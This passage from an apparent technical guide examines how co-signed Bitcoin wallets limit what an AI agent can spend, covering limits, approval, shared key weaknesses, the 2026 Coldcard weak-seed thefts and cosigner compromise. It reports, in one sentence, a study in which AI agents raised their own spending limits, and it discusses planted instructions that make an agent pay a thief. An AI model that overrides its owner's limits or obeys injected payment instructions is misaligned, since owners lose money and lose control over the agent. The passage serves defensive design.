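The cosigner can also sign last and broadcast the transaction, so that the agent can't hold payments back. This works well in the script design, but it doesn't work in the MuSig2 mode where the cosigner stores no nonces, because there the agent receives the cosigner's partial signature and completes the payment.

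A built-in expiry would require a change to Bitcoin's rules. *Input-triggered transaction expiry* (2026) proposes making a transaction fail if one of its inputs confirmed too late, but that wouldn't set a deadline for spending a coin that had already confirmed.

The daily limit can also let the agent spend more than the owner approved. You et al. note that a daily allowance of p permits 7p over seven days. If an owner approves a single purchase of 50,000 sats but gives the agent a limit of 50,000 a day for a week, the agent can spend 350,000. A separate total budget of 50,000 for the task would prevent this.

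A mandate may also specify which order a payment is for. *Signed but Unbound* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that the network enforces only the details in the signed payment, leaving any other terms up to whoever holds it. In the paper's tests on Ethereum-style payments, an attacker could present a payment for one order as payment for another of the same price. Including a hash of the order's terms in the signed data prevented this. A Bitcoin seller can get much the same result by using a new address for each order.

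### What each remedy costs

An allowlist blocks new sellers, and someone the owner trusts has to approve every new address that a known seller uses. In Ghosh's scripted tests, an allowlist stopped 100 of 140 harmful scenarios but also blocked 20 of 120 harmless ones, including every trade on an honest exchange pool that wasn't on the list.

A lower limit for unlisted payees is a reasonable compromise. If the agent can spend 50,000 sats a day in total but only 5,000 of that on unlisted payees, the most it can lose to them between weekly reviews is 40,000 sats instead of 400,000. The agent can still try out small sellers, but it needs the owner's approval to buy a 30,000-sat dataset from one of them.

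A delay before signing gives the owner time to refuse. If the cosigner waits w days before it signs, the attacker's last w days of requests are still pending when the owner freezes the wallet. As long as w is no greater than d, the maximum loss becomes:

L × (d − w + 1)

With a weekly review, a one-day delay reduces the loss only from 400,000 sats to 350,000, and it makes every seller wait a day. The delay helps much more if the owner reviews pending payments daily, because they can then refuse a bad one before the cosigner signs it.

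Human approval can catch a payment that fits the rules but makes no sense, if the owner gets accurate information and takes the time to read it. In the 2025 theft from the exchange Bybit, the signers approved a different transaction from the one shown on the signing screen (You et al.). *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) tested AI models as approvers, with no human participants. The models caught 30% of bad requests when shown the agent's own description, but 98% when shown a summary built from the actual request.

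An accurate screen doesn't reveal a false invoice. The Passport or Coldcard may correctly show the transaction's address and amount, and both may match the invoice, but the address belongs to the thief. The owner has to get the seller's address from a source that neither the agent nor the invoice supplied, which takes time for each new seller.

Frequent approval requests also wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work with files and finds that user review contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the actions had gone through under automatic approval, which some users turn on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. An owner who has to approve 20 small purchases a day may well start approving them without reading. Approval is more useful for the few payments that are large or go to someone new.

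A small balance is the only remedy here that limits the loss even if nobody notices the theft. If the wallet holds 200,000 sats and the owner refills it by hand, an attacker can't take more than 200,000 before the next refill. An agent that spends 20,000 sats a day needs a refill every ten days. At 154 vB each, the refills cost about 17,000 sats a year at 3 sats/vB and 281,000 at 50 sats/vB. Before each refill, the owner can also check what the last 200,000 sats bought.

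## What if the cosigner is compromised, unreachable or given new limits?

Two keys protect money much better than one, but only if the same event can't expose both. Suppose a thief has a 1% chance each year of getting the agent's key and a separate 1% chance of getting the cosigner's. If the two risks are independent, the chance of getting both is 1% × 1% = 0.01%, or one in 10,000. Now add a 0.5% yearly chance of an event that exposes both keys at once, such as a break-in at the one data centre that houses both machines. The total becomes:

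0.5% + 99.5% × 0.01% ≈ 0.51%

This is about 50 times the earlier risk. Guarding each key better would barely help, since halving both 1% risks would lower the total only to about 0.50%. Moving one machine elsewhere would bring the total back to about 0.01%.

### What the two keys may have in common

| Shared cause | Where it can arise | How to separate the keys |
|---|---|---|
| Host | PRECOP's batch software and its signer appear to run on one machine | Separate machines, with no remote access from one to the other |
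| Vendor | Nunchuk supplies the agent's wallet program and also holds the platform key | A cosigner from another maker |
| Cloud account | The agent's server and the cosigner's enclave belong to one Amazon account | Separate accounts with different administrators |
| Login | The agent's machine stays logged in to the account that controls the policy | A login that the agent can't use |
| Firmware | Two of the wallet's keys come from the same kind of hardware wallet | Devices with unrelated code |

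When the two keys are on different machines, it's easy to overlook that one vendor supplies both the wallet program and the cosigning server. Nunchuk's server can't read the agent's key, but a malicious update to the wallet program could send that key to an attacker. If the attacker also controlled the server, they could produce both signatures. Outsiders can inspect updates because the program is open source, but not in time to protect an owner who installs each version the day it's released.

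Shared firmware can defeat even keys that two people generate in different countries, as the Coldcard thefts showed.

### The Coldcard thefts of July 2026

In late July 2026, an attacker took 1,082.65 bitcoin, then worth about 70 million dollars, from 1,196 addresses in 41 minutes. The Hacker News' *Coldcard Hardware Wallet Flaw Linked to $70 Million Bitcoin Theft* (2026) credits these figures to Galaxy Research, which mapped the sweep. By 10 August, *Why the latest Bitcoin hack hurt more than most* (Roberts, 2026) put the losses at 100 million dollars or more. According to BTC-ECHO's *Bitcoin Hack bei Coldcard*, the final report from Coinkite, Coldcard's manufacturer, puts them at about 1,778.84 bitcoin, or 114 million dollars.

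A wallet derives all its private keys from a seed, which is a large random number. Coinkite's *Coldcard Security Advisory* (2026) explains that the thieves recreated weak seeds on their own computers, so they didn't need access to any device. The Coldcard has a hardware random number generator, but from March 2021 its firmware created seeds with a software generator that started from the chip's ID number and its timers.

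A build setting caused the switch. Coinkite had set it to zero to turn off the random number code in MicroPython, the software platform underneath the firmware. Block's *Predictable RNG Fallback and 32-Bit Reseed in COLDCARD Firmware* explains that a cryptographic library checked only whether the setting existed, not its value. Zero actually selected MicroPython's software generator, which had the function name the library required, so the build succeeded.

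The damage depends on the model:

- Mk2 and Mk3 seeds have about 40 bits of randomness instead of 128, by Coinkite's estimate. At an assumed million guesses a second, an attacker could try all the possibilities in about 13 days.
- Mk4, Mk5 and Q seeds have about 72 bits, because these models mix in extra randomness from a separate chip. Block warns against relying on that figure, since only 32 bits of the extra randomness reach the generator. If an attacker knew the chip's ID, its timers and the earlier calls to the generator, they would have at most 4.3 billion seeds to try, or just over an hour's work at the same speed.

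Coinkite lists the affected firmware as versions 4.0.1 to 4.1.9 on the Mk2 and Mk3, anything before 5.6.0 on the Mk4 and Mk5, and anything before 1.5.0Q on the Q. Block's range for the older models starts at 4.0.0, and the experimental "Edge" releases have separate version numbers. Whether a seed is affected depends on the version that created it, so updating the device or moving the seed to another wallet doesn't repair it. Coinkite exempts seeds to which the owner added at least 50 private dice rolls.

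The evidence linking the flaw to the thefts is strong but incomplete. The Hacker News reported in August that no one had publicly reported rebuilding a victim's seed and matching it to an emptied address. But Bitcoin Optech (2026) reported that several developers had quickly reproduced the attack with help from AI models.

### Were agents' wallets exposed?

Neither Coinkite's advisory nor Block's analysis mentions agents' wallets, so it is unclear whether any were among the victims. Some of these wallets probably had weak keys, though. Nunchuk's *Bitcoin agents with bounded authority* suggests keeping the agent's key on a Coldcard in HSM mode. Nunchuk launched its agent software in April 2026, and Coinkite released the fixed firmware on 31 July. An owner who created the agent's seed on a current Coldcard model between those dates got a weak key unless they added enough dice rolls.

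In Nunchuk's two-of-three wallet, a thief who calculated the agent's key would still need a second key, and Nunchuk would still apply the owner's limits when signing with the platform key. But if the owner's key also came from an affected Coldcard, the thief could calculate both and take everything without Nunchuk's signature. Block notes that multisignature wallets made up entirely of vulnerable devices remain exposed, but a two-of-three wallet is exposed if just two of its keys are vulnerable.

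A two-of-two wallet with a Coldcard as the cosigner would be less secure than its script suggests, because an intruder on the agent's machine could work out the Coldcard's private key by guessing its seed. To check a guess, an attacker needs a public key or an address to compare it with. An outsider looking at an unspent two-of-two SegWit address sees only a hash that covers both keys, but the intruder has the wallet's descriptor, which contains the cosigner's public key. If the intruder also has the agent's private key, they could empty the wallet without sending the Coldcard a request, so its limits and logs would never apply.

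The weak generator also supplied secrets for some of the Coldcard's other protections. According to Block, these include the random material behind HSM mode's confirmation codes and the shared secret for Web2FA, a second-factor login. Block hasn't assessed how serious each weakness is. An owner who added a second factor may still have relied on the same generator for both factors.

BTC-ECHO reports that at least 15 reviews, including paid audits, missed the bug. The reviewers had confirmed that the code for the hardware generator was present, but not that seed creation used it. Coinkite says in *Adding to the Public Record on Our Ongoing Investigation* that AI-assisted reviews before the thefts also missed it, as did Kimi K3, Claude Fable and Codex 5.6 in later tests. A long list of audits is therefore weak evidence that two devices running the same code won't fail together.

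The owner should choose keys whose seeds come from unrelated code, or add dice rolls to at least one of the seeds. Brand is an imperfect guide to whether the code is unrelated. Another manufacturer's device could contain the same faulty library, while Coinkite's own TAPSIGNER was unaffected because its code is different.

Replacing a weak key means creating a new wallet, because the keys determine the address. The owner generates a new seed on patched firmware, builds and checks a new descriptor, and has the existing signers move every coin to the new wallet. The cosigner's policy must permit that transfer, so it helps to set up an owner-approved exception before an emergency.

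### What an attacker gets from a cosigner

The Bitcoin network counts a cosigner's key as one signature, whether the key is held on a server, on a device or in an enclave. An attacker who takes over the cosigner in a properly built two-of-two wallet can't spend without the agent. But they can switch off the limits, and then a wallet holding 1,000,000 sats can be emptied by a single planted instruction that makes the agent pay out that amount.

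| Cosigner | How an attacker might take control | Gain in a two-of-two | Gain in a two-of-three with an owner's key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's server | Break into the company or recruit an employee | Unlimited approval of agents' payments, for many customers at once | The same, and spending without the agent if they also have the owner's key |
| Hardware device | Copy its seed or exploit its firmware | Unlimited approval for one wallet, or for many if they share a flaw | The same, and spending without the agent if they also have the owner's key |
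| Enclave | Break its isolation or take over the cloud account behind it | Unlimited approval for every wallet the enclave serves | The same, and spending without the agent if they also have the owner's key |

Some designs give the cosigner more power than this. In the two-of-two, Foundation's Passport can spend coins alone once they are 30 days old, so a thief with its seed can take those coins without the agent's signature.

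A hardware security module, like the one that holds Nunchuk's platform key, makes a key hard to copy but doesn't stop someone from misusing it. An intruder who controls the server in front of the module may be able to make it sign anything. They lose that ability when the company removes them, though any signatures already collected remain valid. A copied key, by contrast, can be used to sign until the owner moves the coins.

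A flaw in the cosigner's checks can be as harmful as a stolen key. Coinkite's historical disclosures include an older Coldcard flaw that could make an attacker's multisignature output pass as the wallet's own change. If a cosigner had a similar flaw, an agent could send the whole balance to a thief while the recorded net outflow stayed close to zero. Coinkite fixed the Coldcard flaw in firmware 3.0.6 and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

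An owner who uses an enclave has to trust its maker. Laz1m0v lists among PRECOP's limitations that "covenant enforcement depends on AWS Nitro Enclave physical security". AWS Nitro is Amazon's enclave system, and the covenant is PRECOP's set of spending rules. He also names Amazon's key management service, KMS, as a way to get the key, which may not require attacking the hardware. If KMS releases the key only to approved code, someone who can edit the approval rule could have it released to other code.

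Laz1m0v's remedy for a compromised enclave is to let human administrators spend coins that are at least 144 blocks old, or about a day. But a thief who has the key can spend immediately, so the administrators can save only the coins that have reached that age and that they move before the thief does. PRECOP's agent wallet is more exposed than a two-of-two because the thief doesn't need the agent's signature.

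If an owner suspects the cosigner is compromised, the safest first step is to shut down the agent and disconnect its key, because the attacker needs both signatures. The owner can then check the pending payments and move the coins, either with both signers under close supervision or through the recovery path.

### Who can raise the limit

An attacker who controls the agent and can change the cosigner's policy can drain the wallet without compromising the cosigner. If the wallet holds 1,000,000 sats and has a limit of 50,000 a day, the attacker can raise the limit to 1,000,000 and take everything in one payment. The cosigner will sign it because it follows the new policy. Adding the attacker's address to the allowlist or removing a signing delay can do similar damage.

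The party that spends shouldn't be able to change the rules. Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues found in *I-HITL* (2026) that AI agents raised their own spending limits when they could access the approval channel.

Nunchuk promises that anything outside the policy needs human approval, but its page doesn't specify who must approve a change to the spending limit. Its example sets the 100-dollar daily limit with a command in the same program that the agent uses, after a login on the same machine. An owner can test this by trying to raise the limit by one dollar from the agent's machine. If the change takes effect without any action on the owner's own device, the limit restrains only an honest agent, because an intruder on that machine could raise it.

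Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, separates the two roles more clearly in the Agent Controls it introduced in November 2026. The controls apply to AI agents that trade in a customer's exchange account. The owner changes the limits in the Coinbase app or on the website, after logging in with a password and a second factor, according to The Paypers. Coinbase's servers enforce the limits. Coinbase documents a tool that lets the agent read its limits, but says neither the agent nor the owner's prompt can change them.

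The owner can set a maximum for each order and for any 24 hours, and can have trading stop once the portfolio has fallen by a chosen percentage. There are some gaps:

- If the owner sets no limits, Coinbase doesn't cap orders at all.
- Coinbase values an order without its fees, and a market order can end up costing more than the estimate.
- The limits don't cover closing a position, converting one currency to another or moving money between the owner's portfolios.

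The agent can't withdraw money either, except for payments of up to 5 USDC (a digital dollar) each to selected data providers. A manipulated agent therefore can't send the owner's bitcoin to a thief, although it can still lose money through bad trades. The tradeoff is that Coinbase holds the keys, so the owner has no recovery path if the company freezes the account.

A co-signed Bitcoin wallet could use the same separation without giving up the keys. The cosigner would accept a new policy only if the owner had signed it with their own key, on a device the agent can't reach. Each policy needs a version number, and the cosigner has to reject any number that isn't higher than the last. Otherwise, an intruder could resubmit an old policy that allowed ten times as much spending.

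A lower limit can take effect immediately, since at worst it stops payments. An increase could wait a day while the cosigner notifies the owner, so that someone who steals the owner's login or signing key can't use the higher limit right away. A freeze should also take effect immediately, but lifting it should be as hard as raising the limit.

### When the cosigner doesn't answer

If the cosigner of a two-of-two wallet is unreachable, all spending stops until it returns or the recovery path opens. An agent that rents computing power by the hour could lose its servers, and whatever was running on them, long before a 30-day timelock ends.

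An intruder on the agent's machine can also cause an outage, for example by sending a Coldcard enough bad requests to make it log itself out. The trade-off is sensible because the money stays in the wallet, but the owner has to be able to restart the device.

A copy of the cosigner in a second data centre would shorten outages without giving anyone new spending power. The two copies would need to share a running total of spending and, with MuSig2, avoid reusing nonces. Alternatively, the agent could keep a day's spending, say 50,000 sats, in its own wallet. It could then make urgent payments for a day during an outage, but the owner's maximum loss would rise by 50,000 sats.

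A third key makes outages much rarer. Suppose each signer is available 99% of the time, independently of the others. A two-of-two wallet is then down for about seven days a year. A two-of-three wallet is down only when at least two signers are missing, or about 2.6 hours a year.

But a two-of-three wallet has three pairs of keys that can spend, while a two-of-two has only one. With the earlier 1% yearly risk for each key, the chance that a thief gets at least two keys is about 0.03%, three times the risk for a two-of-two. The owner accepts a slightly higher risk of theft for much less downtime. Shared weaknesses also matter more, because a thief can steal the funds if any two of the three keys have the same weakness.

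| | Two-of-two with timelocked recovery | Two-of-three with an owner's key |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that can spend | Agent and cosigner | Agent and cosigner, agent and owner, cosigner and owner |
| Cosigner offline | All spending stops until it returns or the timelock ends | Owner and agent can pay |
| Agent's key lost | Owner waits for the timelock | Owner and cosigner can move the money immediately |
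| Agent and cosigner both gone | Owner recovers alone after the timelock | Money is stuck, unless the wallet adds a recovery path |
| Thief has the owner's key | Can take any coin older than the timelock | Needs one more key |
| Keys that must stay safe to prevent immediate theft | One of two | Two of three |
| Yearly downtime in the example | About seven days | About 2.6 hours |

The example assumes that every signer can respond immediately. If the owner's key is in a bank safe, the outage lasts until someone fetches it. Keeping the key online would shorten the outage but make the key easier to steal.

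It matters who has the third key. In Foundation's cloud-assisted version, the three keys belong to the agent, the Passport and Nunchuk:

`wsh(multi(2, agent, prime, platform_key))`

Unlike Foundation's two-of-two, this script has no timelocked recovery. If the agent's machine fails and Nunchuk closes, the Passport alone can never move the coins. A backup of the agent's key would prevent this, as long as the owner keeps it away from the Passport.

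A Taproot wallet can combine a two-of-three with recovery by adding a leaf to the earlier three-signer descriptor:

`tr(musig(A,C)/0/*,{{and_v(v:pk(A/0/*),pk(O/0/*)),and_v(v:pk(C/0/*),pk(O/1/*))},and_v(v:pk(O/2/*),older(12960))})`

Everyday payments cost the same as before. Spending with the owner and one other signer takes about 8 vB more because the script tree is deeper. The coins need regular renewal, as in the two-of-two design.

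The two-of-two is a good choice for a small balance and payments that can wait, particularly if the cosigner is a device the owner can restart. The two-of-three with a recovery leaf is better for an agent whose missed payments would cost more than the extra theft risk. In that case, the owner's key should come from a different maker and stay off the agent's machine.

### What the cosigner learns

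A cosigner that enforces limits has to see each payment's amount, destination and fee. It also needs the descriptor to recognise change. With the descriptor, it can derive every address in the wallet and look up the balance, all deposits and any payments it didn't sign.

This record may show the cosigner's operator how a company trades, for example if the company's agent buys weather data and shipping records every morning. The policy also reveals the names of approved suppliers, if the owner labels them, and how much the agent can spend without approval. A thief who stole these records from the operator would know which wallets hold the most money and how large a false invoice could be without needing the owner's approval.

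If the cosigner is a Passport or Coldcard on the owner's desk, the information stays with the owner. An enclave could hide the contents of requests from the server's operator, who would still see when they arrive. A blinded cosigner receives the least information but can also check less.

MuSig2 hides the two-of-two from people who study the blockchain, but not from the cosigner. In a two-of-three with two cosigners, both can see the whole wallet, including payments that only the other one signed. The owner can't take back a descriptor after sharing it, so after a change of vendor, the old vendor can still watch the old addresses and see the transfer that empties them. The owner should therefore stop accepting deposits there and avoid sending all the coins to the new wallet in one recognisable transaction.
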